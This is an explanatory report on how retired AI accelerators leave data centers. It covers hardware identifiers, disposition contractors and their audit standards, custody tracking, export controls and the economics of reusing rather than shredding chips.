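# Decommissioning and certified destruction of AI accelerators

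## How AI accelerators leave a data center

An AI accelerator is a processor designed for the arithmetic used in artificial intelligence, such as an Nvidia GPU (graphics processing unit) or a Google TPU (tensor processing unit). Data centers run thousands of accelerators and eventually retire them. The operator can reuse a retired accelerator, working or not, elsewhere in the company, sell it, send it to be stripped for parts, or have it shredded. Operators usually hire contractors for at least some of this work. These contractors belong to the IT asset disposition (ITAD) industry, which collects, wipes, resells, dismantles and recycles retired computer equipment. After destroying equipment or data, the contractor issues a certificate of destruction, a signed statement that it has destroyed the listed items or the data on them.

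This arrangement attracts little outside interest when it covers office computers. AI accelerators attract more because a working one stays useful for years and the US government restricts who may have the more powerful ones. Some people would keep relying on audited contractors, some want reuse to take priority over destruction, and some want an official record of each chip that stays open until someone has verified its destruction. To judge between these options, a reader needs to know what the hardware consists of and who holds it at each stage as it leaves the data center.

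### From die to rack

An AI chip consists of several parts nested inside one another. The innermost is the die, the piece of silicon that carries the processor's circuits. In Nvidia's H100, a data center accelerator that went on sale in 2022, the die measures about eight square centimeters. Stacks of memory chips sit beside it, connected to it by a thin layer of silicon underneath. The die and memory together make up the package, which the factory solders to a small circuit board. The result is either a card for an ordinary server slot or a module that bolts onto a larger board. In the most common layout for heavy AI work, eight modules share one baseboard with switch chips that pass data between them. The baseboard goes into a server with conventional processors, drives and power supplies, and the server goes into a rack. One such server, Nvidia's DGX H100, can cost more than $200,000 and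 draw up to 10.2 kilowatts, according to *AI Is Accelerating Data Center Refresh Cycles. ITAD Must Keep Pace* (2026), by the contractor SK Tes.

A technician can remove a module from its baseboard with hand tools, but removing the package from the module requires heat and specialized equipment. The module or card is therefore normally the smallest piece transferred as a working accelerator.

| Level | Contents | Identifiers |
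|---|---|---|
| Die | The processor itself | Secret key in its fuses (H100 and later Nvidia data center models) |
| Package | Die and memory stacks | Maker's part and production marks |
| Module or card | Package on a circuit board | Printed serial number and bar code; electronic ID readable by software |
| Baseboard | Usually eight modules | Its own board serial number |
| Server | Baseboard, processors, drives | Maker's serial number; owner's asset tag |
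| Rack | Servers, power and cooling | Owner's asset tag and floor position |

The printed serial number is the easiest of these to use. Nvidia puts one on every GPU, with a bar code (Nvidia 2023), and an administrator can also read it remotely through the server's management controller. According to Nvidia's manual for nvidia-smi, a command-line tool for managing GPUs, users can select a device by board serial number, UUID (a long electronic identifier) or PCI bus ID. The bus ID identifies only a position in the machine, so it does not stay with a module that is moved. A UUID can identify a part, according to Dell's *PowerEdge* support article on finding failed cards, though the serial number "is easier to search for."

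Labels are attached to the board, so peeling off the sticker or moving the package to a different board separates the chip from its printed number. A key inside the die is much harder to separate from the chip. Nvidia burns a unique private key into the fuses of every H100 during production and issues a certificate for the matching public key, according to Edgeless Systems' *Nvidia Hopper H100*. The chip can use this key to prove its identity, a process called attestation. In outline, a verifier sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip returns a report containing that number and a set of measurements of its firmware, signed with the private key, and the verifier checks the signature against Nvidia's certificate. The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old answer. Nvidia built the feature for confidential computing, where customers want to be sure they are sending data to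 genuine, unmodified hardware, but an inspector could use the same signature to identify the chip in a slot. Attestation can show that a particular chip is present, but it can't confirm that a chip was destroyed, because a chip must be powered and working to sign anything and may fail to respond for many other reasons.

Inventories normally record much less than the hardware would allow. They list servers by serial number or asset tag, and then the drives, because the drives hold the data that privacy law and security policy cover. An accelerator's main memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so security teams have little reason to track the module separately. In Data Center Frontier's *DCF Trends Summit*, an account of a conference podcast from August 2026, Josh Humm of the contractor Dynamic Lifecycle Innovations recommends tracking systems that keep equipment linked to its components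 throughout the process, such as a server to the drives removed from it. That advice would cover accelerators too. In practice, even the server lists have gaps. SK Tes reports that many organizations begin a decommissioning project with incomplete inventories and outdated documentation.

A custody record lists who has held a given chip, where and when, from manufacture to end of life. It requires an entry for each module and a new one each time the module changes holder. The serial numbers and keys for this already exist, but operators have no common practice of recording them. Proposals for an official chip registry aim to fill this gap.

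### Why operators retire them

The simplest reason an accelerator leaves a data center is that it fails, and failed accelerators tend to be removed one at a time. When a GPU starts to produce memory errors, a technician uses the software's error report to find the slot, then replaces the module or card. The failed part commonly goes back to the manufacturer or server vendor under warranty, so it may leave separately from its server.

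Whole servers mostly leave for economic reasons. SK Tes says that performance requirements, not equipment failure, drive many AI refreshes. A data center has a fixed supply of electricity and cooling, and an old accelerator does less work per kilowatt than a new one could. The accounting scholar Rajgopal (2026) explains in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that a chip can be economically obsolete while it is still running. High prices for used parts can also lead to earlier replacement. Humm says that some of Dynamic's customers have moved planned refreshes forward because unusually strong component prices offset more of the cost of new machines.

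Equipment can also leave a data center when its lease ends. The company renting it must return it, whatever its condition, or renew the lease, and the leasing firm decides who gets returned equipment next. Lease returns are a large channel for enterprise hardware in general. *Inside HPE Erskine* (Martins, 2026) reports that 56% of the assets returned to the server maker HPE's renewal centers arrive at lease end. That figure covers PCs and ordinary servers as well as any equipment with accelerators.

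### One server's route out

When an operator retires an eight-accelerator server, engineers first stop the scheduling software from sending it new work, move running jobs elsewhere or let them finish, and check that nothing else depends on the machine. This check takes care in a poorly documented facility, where switching off the wrong server can interrupt a customer's service.

The next step is sanitization, which makes the data on a device unrecoverable, with or without destroying the device. Staff either wipe the drives in place or pull them. Dynamic recently cleared an on-premises data center of roughly 8 to 10 megawatts in Colorado over about three months. Its technicians wiped hard drives at the facility and shredded on site any that they could not wipe. Doing this work on site ensures that no readable storage leaves the building. The eight accelerators normally stay in the server throughout.

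Technicians then disconnect the machine and take it out of the rack. Two people and a lift may be enough for older air-cooled servers. Liquid-cooled systems have coolant lines and manifolds to detach first, and Humm says some AI systems weigh 5,000 to 6,000 pounds and need special rigging. Someone scans the serial number or asset tag and checks it against the inventory. If the inventory lists only the server, this check confirms that the server is present but not that eight accelerators are inside it.

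The server often changes hands for the first time in the data hall, when the operator has hired a decommissioning firm to remove it. That firm may pass it to a transport company, which delivers it to a processing plant. The processor may send it on to a refurbisher, the refurbisher may send it to a remarketer, and anything nobody wants goes to a recycler. Data Center Frontier lists all six as possible holders after the data hall, and Humm identifies the handoffs between them as some of the main points of exposure. He has a commercial reason to stress this, since Dynamic sells a service that keeps most of those steps inside one company. But he is right that the handoffs are a risk, because equipment can be miscounted at each one and the operator has a contract with only some of the firms. The trade calls the others downstream vendors, meaning any firm to which a disposition contractor passes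 equipment or material.

At the processing plant, workers identify the model and test it. Reading the part number is not enough for resale, so they run the processors and memory and grade the results. After that the possibilities are these:

- Redeployment. The server, or its modules, goes back to the operator for less demanding work. Custody returns to the original holder, or never left if the operator did the testing itself.
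- Resale. The contractor sells the machine whole, to a user or to a trader who will sell it again. The buyer becomes the new holder.
- Parts. Technicians take out the accelerators, memory and processors and sell them separately, and the empty chassis goes to recycling.
- Shredding. A machine cuts the equipment into fragments, and the recycler sells the sorted material to smelters and other downstream vendors.

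The eight accelerators in a server can leave the data center separately. Five might go to a buyer inside a rebuilt server, two might leave as spares, and one might fail its test and be shredded. Once they are separated, the server's serial number is no longer a useful way to track them, and tracking them requires a list of module serial numbers. Humm tells customers to ask for a report that breaks down the money recovered from whole systems, chassis, memory, processors, storage and recycling. A customer could receive a correct report of this kind and still not know where a given H100 went.

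A sale abroad may also require permission from the US government. Since 2023, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security has controlled accelerators mainly by their total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of those operations. Data center chips that score 4,800 or more, and servers that contain them, need a license for export to China and a list of other countries. Some lower-scoring chips also need one if their performance per unit of chip area is high enough. Nvidia's A100, on sale since 2020, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992, just above the threshold. The H100 scores about 15,800. The score does not depend on a chip's age, book value or number of previous owners, so a working A100 needs the same license after six years in a rack as it did when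 new. The rules also cover later re-export from a third country.

### Contractors and in-house programs

The firms that do this work range from local recyclers to multinationals. SK Tes has more than 40 facilities in 22 countries. Re-Teck, part of the Hong Kong-based Li-Tong Group, says its sites in North America, Europe and Asia process more than 100 million devices a year, according to the trade publication Resource Recycling. Iron Mountain, best known for storing paper archives, and Sims Lifecycle Services, which grew out of a scrap metal group, also work for large data centers. Dynamic is a smaller US competitor. These companies advertise certifications under industry standards for recycling and data destruction, and the certifying bodies audit the companies.

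Server makers run their own disposition businesses. HPE's center at Erskine in Scotland handles 8,000 to 9,000 items a day. About 90% of its business is wholesale, so the next holder is usually a trader rather than the eventual user. Martins reports that HPE says it processed 4.3 million assets worldwide in 2025 and that 84% were reused in some way or refurbished and resold.

Hyperscalers, the few companies with the largest cloud data centers, do much of the early work themselves. Microsoft says staff at its Circular Centers sort retired servers and parts for reuse, and Google says it refurbishes servers for its own fleet and sells surplus components after wiping them. IDC's *A blueprint for total asset life-cycle ownership* (2026), a market research brief that Iron Mountain distributes, says more generally that hyperscalers "cascade" GPUs to further uses, recover components from expensive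 GPU servers, and resell what they cannot redeploy. Iron Mountain sells services for each of those steps, so the brief is better evidence of what contractors offer than of how many accelerators take each path. Meta is an exception on resale, since Rajgopal describes it as a company that never sells its chips.

In-house handling reduces the number of parties that hold a chip, but it also hides the chip's retirement from outsiders. Moving a chip from one hall to another within the same company involves no sale or outside contractor that they could observe.

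### How long chips stay in service

Estimates of an accelerator's working life differ by a factor of four or more. Some come from disposition contractors and others from the financial accounts of companies, which spread the cost of equipment over its useful life. Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon (2026) give their figures in their annual reports. Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years* quotes Meta's filing, and *CoreWeave, Twenty-Seven Years*, from the investor newsletter Cape Fear Advisors, gives the figure for CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out GPUs.

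| Source of the figure | Equipment | Stated life or refresh interval |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, year to June 2026 | Servers and network equipment | 2 to 6 years |
| Alphabet, 2025 | Servers and network equipment | Generally 6 years |
| Amazon, 2025 | Servers and network equipment | 5 to 6 years |
| Meta, 2025 | Most servers and network assets | 5.5 years |
| CoreWeave, since 2023 | Computing equipment | 6 years |
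| Re-Teck | Hyperscalers' core servers | 3 to 5 years |
| Dynamic | New GPU systems | 18 to 24 months |
| SK Tes | GPU-dense AI servers | As little as 10 to 18 months |

Differing definitions explain part of the gap. *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026) explains that useful life in accounting is the period over which the owner expects to use the asset, which does not directly measure how long the hardware can physically run. Contractors use "refresh" to mean replacing old equipment with new. If a company replaces a server after two years but moves it to lighter work, the server's service life may still reach six years. The accounting categories are also broad, so a six-year average for servers and network gear could include accelerators that leave after four.

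Each side benefits financially from its own estimate. Contractors earn money on volume, and a customer who expects to replace everything in 18 months has reason to sign a disposition contract now. Neither Humm nor SK Tes says how many servers the short intervals are based on. Cloud companies report higher profits when they assume longer equipment lives. Meta's latest extension cut its 2025 depreciation by $2.92 billion. The investor Michael Burry has accused the industry of understating depreciation by some $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Cooper finds the estimates reasonable on the whole, partly because a company that overestimates equipment life must eventually take a visible loss. Amazon took a similar loss, with charges of about $920 million on equipment it had decided to retire early. It also cut the assumed life of some equipment from six years to five from January 2025, and gave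 the pace of AI development as the reason in its *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements*.

The filings deserve more weight than the sales material because auditors examine them and errors cost money. Even Amazon only cut its estimate from six years to five, which is still far longer than 18 months. The rental market also suggests a longer working life. In CoreWeave's *CRWV Q4 2025 Earnings Call*, executives said that average H100 prices had ended 2025 within 10% of where they began, that A100 prices had risen, and that customers were signing new contracts for older chips before they became available. CoreWeave owns many of these chips and has an interest in reassuring investors about them, but it is hard to reconcile a two-year working life with customers signing new contracts for a five-year-old model.

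When large numbers of accelerators start to leave data centers depends on how long operators keep them. Linda Li, Re-Teck's chief strategy officer, told Resource Recycling in March 2026 that the first real wave of GPU-dense servers would probably enter decommissioning between 2026 and 2029. She based this on the surge in GPU deployment between 2022 and 2024 and a refresh cycle of three to five years, and she expects retirements to be staggered. With a six-year life, the same purchases would come out between 2028 and 2030, and a June 2026 article in the same publication says large numbers of devices will come out around 2029 to 2031. Re-Teck would profit from an early wave. *AI's GPU Refresh Cycle Is Becoming a Stranded-Capital Problem* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by October Li was urging operators to plan the next use of AI hardware before first deploying it.

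How much equipment will eventually be retired is more certain than when. The original cost of Microsoft's servers, network equipment and software rose from $132.8 billion to $215.9 billion in the year to June 2026, so more than a third of what it held at the end of that year, by cost, was less than a year old. The first of that equipment would be retired in early 2027 on an 18-month replacement cycle, or in mid-2031 if it stays in use for six years.

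## The case for audited contractors and certificates

The simplest policy for retired accelerators is to keep the present system. Disposition contractors already work under audited standards, give customers itemized records of the equipment they process, and owe damages when they break a contract. The industry sees an accelerator as another piece of retired equipment, though worth more than most, and an operator who wants every accelerator listed can ask for that in the contract. The argument depends mostly on four standards: NIST SP 800-88, R2v3, NAID AAA and e-Stewards.

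### What the standards require

NIST SP 800-88 is the US government's guide to sanitization. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the current version, Revision 2, as Chandramouli and Hibbard's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025) in September 2025, replacing a text from 2014. The public draft from July of that year describes three methods:

- Clear. Someone overwrites the data, or resets the device to its factory state, through the device's ordinary interface. This defeats simple attempts at recovery.
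- Purge. A stronger technique makes recovery infeasible even for an advanced laboratory but leaves the device potentially reusable. One example is cryptographic erase, which wipes the key to data that the device has stored only in encrypted form.
- Destroy. Recovery is infeasible for a laboratory, and the device can no longer store anything. Techniques include melting, incineration and shredding.

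In the draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against shredding or pulverizing devices unless they hold only the least sensitive data, because some destructive techniques may stop working as storage becomes denser. Whatever the method, someone then has to check that it ran to completion, which they call verification, and decide whether the result is good enough for the data, which they call validation.

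NIST wrote the guidelines for federal agencies. Other organizations may adopt them voluntarily, and NIST does not inspect contractors that claim to follow them. Even so, customers increasingly insist on them. In *ITAD is moving past its adolescent phase*, the analyst Daoud (2026) cites a benchmarking report from the contractor Sage Sustainable Electronics in which adoption of the NIST guidelines for erasing data rose from 34% to 52% in a year. Daoud adds that clients who once accepted a certificate without asking which standard it followed now specify one.

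R2v3 is the third version of an electronics reuse and recycling standard from the nonprofit Sustainable Electronics Recycling International (SERI). Independent certification bodies audit each facility, normally on a three-year cycle with surveillance audits in between. According to SERI's *Summary of R2 CORE Requirements* (2021), auditors must watch live operations and see evidence for every activity the certificate covers, though they may do one surveillance audit per cycle remotely. SERI also makes its own spot inspections, without waiting for a complaint, and sends assessors to some planned audits to check the auditors' work.

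An R2v3 facility must record the equipment and material that comes in, what happens to it inside, and what goes out. Resource Recycling (2020) reported when the standard was new that this throughput tracking and wider legal oversight were the changes brand owners had asked for most. Processors would have to log arrival dates, the work done on each device and the work still to do, and according to the article, this should help against theft. SERI now sets its own sanitization rules. Its *Specialty Process Requirements* page says R2v3 no longer relies on outside data security standards such as NIST 800-88 or NAID.

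R2v3 requires more tracking of equipment after it leaves the contractor than NIST or NAID AAA does. SERI classes circuit boards as focus materials, which need special handling because they can pollute. A facility must map every downstream vendor that receives them, and the auditor must record a major nonconformity if one is missing. The facility may stop tracking at the first downstream vendor that also holds an R2v3 certificate, provided it registers its part of the chain with SERI. SERI's *R2 Guidance & Knowledge Base* says certified vendors must supply the names and locations of everyone further down if the facility wants them. Vendors without a certificate must pass a due diligence review, and those that sanitize data need a third-party audit of that work, according to the certification body NSF's *R2v3 Certification Transition*. Even a broker that arranges a sale without touching the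 equipment must verify the whole chain.

NAID AAA, a certification program that the trade association i-SIGMA runs for its members, covers data destruction and the security around it. Under i-SIGMA's *Certification Specifications Reference Manual* (2026), contractors have a scheduled audit every two years and are also subject to random unannounced audits. A contractor that turns away an unannounced auditor can face a fine equal to its application fee, another surprise audit within three months and a scheduled one within six.

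Some of these checks are demanding. When a contractor seeks certification for wiping hard drives, the auditor brings two drives loaded with known data for the contractor to erase, and picks two more at random from drives the contractor has already processed. All four go to a data recovery service, and the contractor fails if the service finds data on any of them. The auditor also watches samples of security camera footage, which the contractor must keep for 90 days, and checks staff files for criminal record searches and drug tests.

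For physical destruction, i-SIGMA requires the contractor to record the serial number of every hard drive and return the list to the customer, unless the customer has signed an opt-out. The same applies to solid-state drives "where possible." The remains of drives and circuit boards may go only to recipients certified to ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, and the contractor must give i-SIGMA a list of those recipients and what they do with the material. The list need only cover firms that buy directly from the contractor, not those further downstream.

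e-Stewards is the stricter environmental program. The Basel Action Network, a group that campaigns against the dumping of toxic waste in poorer countries, created it, and its distinctive rules concern hazardous electronics and where recyclers may export them. The network has also hidden trackers in old equipment to see where recyclers send it. A company must hold NAID AAA certification before it can obtain e-Stewards, according to BitRaser's *What is NAID AAA Certification*, so an e-Stewards recycler is also subject to i-SIGMA's surprise audits and its rule on drive serial numbers.

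| | NIST SP 800-88 | R2v3 | NAID AAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who audits | Nobody | Independent certification body | Auditor working for i-SIGMA |
| How often | No schedule | Three-year cycle with surveillance audits | Every two years |
| Visits outside the schedule | None | Spot inspections by SERI | Random unannounced audits |
| Downstream vendors | Next destination, if known | To final disposition, or to the first R2v3-certified vendor | Direct recipients of the remains |
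| Serial numbers | One per storage device on a full certificate | Device records for data sanitization; other equipment by stream | Every hard drive, unless the customer opts out |

Both audit programs have conflicts of interest. R2v3 facilities pay the firms that audit them. i-SIGMA depends on fees from the companies it certifies, and its board makes the final decision on appeals. Such conflicts are common in certification, and they matter less where the test is hard to falsify, as with the drives that go to a recovery laboratory. Neither program has a test as hard to falsify for whether everything that entered a plant was destroyed or sold as the records state. The closest is a rule that contractors who erase magnetic media with a strong magnetic field must show that they processed as many devices as they received.

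### What a certificate lists

The record that Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend is detailed. They want one for each storage device, on paper or in a tracking system, and they point out that a worker can fill in much of it by scanning the bar code on the label. Their draft has these fields:

| Subject | Fields |
|---|---|
| The device | Manufacturer; model; serial number; owner's property number; type of media; the user or computer it came from |
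| The work | Method (clear, purge or destroy); technique; tool and version; how someone verified the result |
| The data | Sensitivity before and after (both optional) |
| What happens next | Destination, if known |
| The person responsible | Name; title; date; place; contact details; signature |

An operator retiring accelerators would need to add to this list. The certificate should give each module's serial number and electronic ID, the serial number of the server it came from, and the firm that received the module or its fragments. It should also give how many modules the contractor received and how many it processed, because a list of destroyed items doesn't show whether any are missing.

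Chandramouli and Hibbard recognize that last problem for drives. They write that a certificate is most useful when the owner also records each device entering service and leaving the place where it was last used. If tracking breaks down before the devices reach the sanitization site, the certificates establish only that certain devices went through the process, not that all of them did. The draft also lets organizations skip certificates for large batches of devices holding very low-sensitivity data.

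### Why the accelerators may not appear

A contractor that follows every one of these rules can still issue a certificate that leaves out the most valuable parts of the server, because the rules were written for other purposes. NIST and i-SIGMA wrote theirs to protect data, and SERI and the Basel Action Network added the aim of keeping toxic material out of the wrong places. Chandramouli and Hibbard write that the security concern "revolves around the recorded data rather than the media itself." An accelerator with no data on it raises no such concern, however high its resale value.

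An accelerator's main memory is volatile, meaning that it empties without power, but a module also has some non-volatile memory, which does not. Hardware makers list the two kinds for their products in a document called a statement of volatility, which customers use to decide what needs sanitizing. Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend asking for one, with the warning that vendors describe volatility in different ways and their statements may not be comparable. For a module of the H100 type, the entries would run roughly as follows:

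| Memory | Contents | With the power off |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory beside the die | Model weights and customers' data during a job | Lost |
| Caches and registers on the die | Data in immediate use | Lost |
| Firmware chip on the board | Startup code | Kept |
| Configuration store on the board | Settings and records of memory errors | Kept |
| Fuses in the die | Secret key and permanent settings | Kept |

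The parts that keep their contents normally hold only the manufacturer's code and the module's own settings. A cautious security team might still worry about tampered firmware, or about settings that reveal something about the operator's network, but these are small concerns compared with a drive full of customer records.

The draft's definition of storage media includes volatile memory, so a strict agency could demand a certificate for every accelerator. Most organizations will not, because Chandramouli and Hibbard tell them to concentrate on memory that keeps its contents without power. i-SIGMA's manual is narrower still, since its definition of a hard drive expressly excludes microchips and microprocessors. A contractor could therefore list every drive from a large cluster by serial number, with the method, date and signature for each, and comply with the rules without mentioning an accelerator.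 The contractor would have correctly told the customer what happened to its data, which is all the customer asked.

Accelerators that fail in service are even less likely to appear in the records. The draft treats a device that goes back to the maker under warranty, and will not return, as having left the organization's control, so the owner should sanitize a drive before sending it. If an accelerator has only volatile memory to worry about, the owner has nothing to sanitize, and nothing prompts them to make a record.

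### One missing chip among 8,000

Suppose an operator retires 1,000 servers with eight accelerators each, and one accelerator disappears between the data hall and the shredder. What the operator can find out depends on how the contractor recorded the shipment.

Weight is the cheapest record to keep, and contractors and smelters use it because scrap sells by weight. An eight-accelerator server weighs about 130 kilograms, so the whole shipment weighs about 130 tonnes. If a module and its heat sink weigh 2 kilograms, the missing one is 0.0015% of the total. A truck scale that reads in steps of 10 kilograms would not register it, and the weight of the packaging alone would vary by more than that.

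A list of servers is far better for most purposes. The operator can match 1,000 serial numbers leaving the data hall against 1,000 arriving at the plant and learn at once if a whole machine is missing. But in this case all 1,000 will match, because the server with the empty socket still arrived, and someone would have to open it to notice the missing module. The list also fails if a thief replaces a good module with a dead one, and a worker who opens that server to count the modules will still find eight.

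With a list of accelerators, the operator has 8,000 module serial numbers to check against, which it can collect over the management network before it switches the servers off. The contractor scans the modules when it unpacks them and gets 7,999 matches. The operator then knows which module is missing and, if everyone who held the shipment scanned it, between which two scans the module disappeared. Scanning would also reveal a swapped module, because its serial number would not be on the list, unless the thief had moved the original label onto it.

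| Question for the operator | Record by weight | Record by server | Record by accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did all 1,000 servers arrive? | Roughly | Yes or no | Yes or no, if it also lists the servers |
| Did all 8,000 accelerators arrive? | Unknown | Unknown unless someone opens the servers | Yes or no |
| Which accelerator is missing? | Unknown | Unknown | Its serial number |
| Who had it last? | Unknown | Unknown | The last holder to scan it |
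| Did a chip found abroad come from this shipment? | Unknown | Unknown | Yes or no, from its serial number |
| Where is the missing chip now? | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The accelerator list only works if the operator's half of it is accurate. Technicians replace failed modules throughout a server's life, so an inventory from the year of purchase would raise false alarms about parts already returned under warranty. If the operator never made a list, the contractor can still calculate that 1,000 servers with eight accelerators each should contain 8,000 and report that one is missing, but nobody can identify which one.

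The labor costs little compared with the value of the equipment. If a worker needs a minute to find and scan each module, 8,000 modules take about 133 hours, or a little over three weeks for one person. The worker spends most of that time opening the servers, which the contractor has to do anyway if it intends to sell the parts separately.

Operators who don't want to inspect every server could have someone open a random sample. If one module is missing, opening 50 of the 1,000 servers gives a 5% chance of finding the server it was taken from. If a dishonest crew had taken one module from each of 80 servers, the same sample would include at least one of those servers about 99% of the time. A customer could therefore detect organized theft fairly cheaply with ordinary spot checks, which supports the industry's claim that the present system can cope. However, the sample would not identify the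 chips missing from unopened servers, and an honest contractor would still need the full list to recover them.

### What customers can add by contract

The standards don't prevent an operator from demanding the full list, and there are signs that some now do. Resource Recycling reported in March 2026 that asset owners increasingly ask for serialized tracking of retired hardware, along with compliance documents and carbon figures. Daoud reports that the recycler ERI has begun to treat AI hardware as a separate stream, and sees this as a sign that some contractors are preparing early. Handling AI hardware separately doesn't necessarily mean recording each chip, and neither article says how many contractors log accelerators individually. A contractor that uses the kind of tracking Humm recommends, with each component tied to its server, could log each accelerator without new technology.

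i-SIGMA even has a category into which a scrapped accelerator would fit. A contractor can earn an endorsement for "product destruction," which covers items that carry no information, such as counterfeits, factory overruns and returned goods. The definition extends to anything the owner considers harmful unless someone destroys it securely. The contractor has to explain its process to the customer in advance, keep the agreement on file for three years, and have its workers sign that removing or using an item can lead to dismissal and possibly prosecution. i-SIGMA lists no serial number rule for this category, however. The contractor could meet the endorsement's terms with a certificate for 8,000 modules, or for so many tonnes of them, and the operator would have to write the serial numbers into the contract itself.

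Australia offers a precedent for tightening the rules without building a separate system. Companies that want to destroy sensitive or classified government information must hold NAID AAA certification with a special government endorsement, or get approval from the agency concerned, according to SCEC, the government's committee on security equipment. For material at the lower of the two levels, i-SIGMA requires the contractor to account for the bins at loading, at unloading and as workers feed the contents into the machine. The contractor must destroy the material the same day, and the agency may send someone to escort the load and watch. The US government could ask for a similar endorsement for accelerators, with a scan of every serial number at the same three points. This would probably cost less than a new inspectorate because i-SIGMA's auditors already visit the plants. The endorsement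 would cover only the contractors that sought it and the chips that operators chose to send them.

The liability part of the industry's case is weaker. i-SIGMA requires a NAID AAA contractor to carry at least $2 million in general liability insurance. A thousand servers at $200,000 each would cost $200 million new, so the minimum cover would replace ten of them, or more at used prices. Large operators can insist on higher limits, and a contractor is liable for losses beyond its insurance, but a small firm may have few other assets. The operator also has to prove its loss, which is difficult if the equipment was recorded only by weight. On its page *Why Become Certified?*, i-SIGMA presents certification as a legal protection for the customer too, because hiring a certified firm counts as due diligence under data protection rules. Those rules concern data, as did the penalties US regulators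 imposed on Morgan Stanley after a firm it had hired resold equipment with customers' records still on it. Operators have no comparable duty to track accelerators that hold no data.

An operator that does ask can learn a good deal about its chips up to the point of sale, but the standards help less after that. Under R2v3, the duty to track equipment downstream ends at final disposition, which SERI defines as either the recovery of materials ready for manufacturing or equipment "documented as working and sanitized." This makes sense for a rule about pollution, since a working machine is not waste. But a working accelerator is also the most useful kind to a buyer whom the export rules bar from having it. SERI requires facilities to prove that their own exports are legal, so a certified contractor that shipped an A100 to China without a license would violate the standard. If the contractor instead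 sells the same working, sanitized chip to a trader in Texas, the standard does not require it to find out where the trader sends it.

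## The case for reuse before destruction

Most owners of a working accelerator would rather sell it than shred it. Resellers also favor reuse because they earn a margin on each sale, and waste researchers favor it because it delays the point when a machine becomes waste. All of them want data centers to redeploy or sell whatever works, strip the rest for parts, and shred only what nobody can use.

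The case for reuse depends on most retired accelerators still working, and failure rates suggest that they do. *Used GPUs for AI* (Philpot) cites Meta's figures from a 54-day training run in which 148 of 16,384 H100s failed. At that rate, about 6% a year, nearly three quarters would run for five years without failing. *DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a cluster of 128 second-hand V100s, the Nvidia data center model before the A100, that had 58 incidents in a year. Software resets fixed 50 of them, and the other eight required new hardware: five processors, two network cards and one GPU. The team had first stress-tested the GPUs and discarded the weak ones, so the result shows how well tested chips hold up but not what share of a retired batch would pass the test.

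### What a used accelerator is worth

In October 2026 the reseller Core 4 Solutions listed a complete AI cluster on eBay for $59.7 million. The price included ground shipping and covered 300 racks with 9,600 A100s and 4,200 AMD processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay*. That is at most about $6,200 per accelerator, since the price also covers the processors, memory, network cards and racks. The figure is based on an asking price, not a completed sale. Eleven people were watching the listing on the day of the news reports, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *AI szuperszámítógépet árulnak az eBay-en* (2026).

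ServerNews' *На eBay выставили б/у суперкомпьютер за $60 миллионов* (2026) roughly values the A100s at $24 million, or $2,500 each, the processors at $3 million, and the memory at $1.1 million. These main parts total $28.1 million, less than half of Core 4's asking price.

Other prices vary just as widely. Core 4 Solutions also sells a refurbished rack of older chips, listed as *AI Computing 80x Nvidia V100 32GB SXM2 GPUs + 200GB Switch*, for $105,000. The table lists both offers with the early 2026 prices that Philpot and Cao and colleagues collected.

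| Equipment | Price per accelerator | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| H100, in an eight-GPU server | $19,000 to $22,500 | Philpot; price includes the server |
| H100 alone | $18,500 | Cao and colleagues |
| A100 80GB card | $18,900 | Philpot; high end of asking prices |
| A100 80GB | $5,800 | Cao and colleagues |
| A100 40GB, refurbished | $7,800 | Philpot; asking price |
| A100 40GB, in the eBay cluster | Up to $6,200 | Core 4; asking price for everything |
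| A100 40GB | $1,900 | Cao and colleagues; eBay listings |
| A100, on an eight-GPU baseboard | $1,800 | Philpot; eBay listing |
| V100 32GB, in a refurbished rack | $1,300 | Core 4; price includes servers and a warranty |
| V100 16GB alone | $60 | Cao and colleagues; bought in bulk |

Part of the spread arises because a refurbisher has tested the chip and may offer a warranty, while someone selling pulled parts on eBay usually does neither. Philpot also warns that private deals can close well below public asking prices. For a bare 40GB A100 module, the version in the eBay cluster, a large buyer would probably pay closer to $2,000 than to $6,200.

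The metal in a scrapped board is worth very little by comparison. Suppose the circuit board weighs half a kilogram and contains 250 grams of gold per tonne, a high concentration for electronic scrap. Its eighth of a gram of gold would be worth about $16 at $130 a gram. A kilogram of copper in the heat sink might add $10 to $15. The total is around $30 before the costs of collection, shredding and refining, so an owner who shreds a $1,900 A100 gives up more than 98% of its value. There is almost no financial case for reusing a 16GB V100, since testing and selling it could easily cost more than the $30 difference between its price and its scrap value.

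### How the memory shortage changes the value of parts

Memory makers have moved production toward the high-bandwidth memory in accelerators, which leaves less capacity for ordinary server modules. Buyers who can't get new modules look for used ones. *Server resale values surge in AI-driven markets* (Daoud, 2026), citing figures from the contractor Sage, reports that server resale values reached roughly 2.5 times their seven-year average in 2025. *Can tech ever be truly circular?* (Martins, 2026) reports that component prices are also leading companies that would once have bought new equipment to reconsider used equipment.

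The memory shortage mainly raises the value of the server around the accelerators. A technician can pull an ordinary memory module and sell it the same day, but can't practically remove the memory inside an accelerator's package for reuse. High memory prices also hurt refurbishers. Philpot points out that a used GPU server often needs new memory and drives, which can cancel out the saving over a new machine.

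These effects are smaller for AI servers than Daoud's averages suggest. In ServerNews' breakdown, memory makes up only 4% of the value of the main parts, so even if its price tripled, the accelerators would still be worth far more than everything else. But the shortage gives traders another reason to break up servers, which makes the accelerators harder to trace.

### The energy spent making and running a chip

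Shredding an accelerator wastes the energy used to make it. Making one H100 card emits the equivalent of about 225 kilograms of carbon dioxide, according to *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production* (2026). Google estimates in *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (2025) that recovering scrap materials could offset at most 4% of the emissions from making the hardware.

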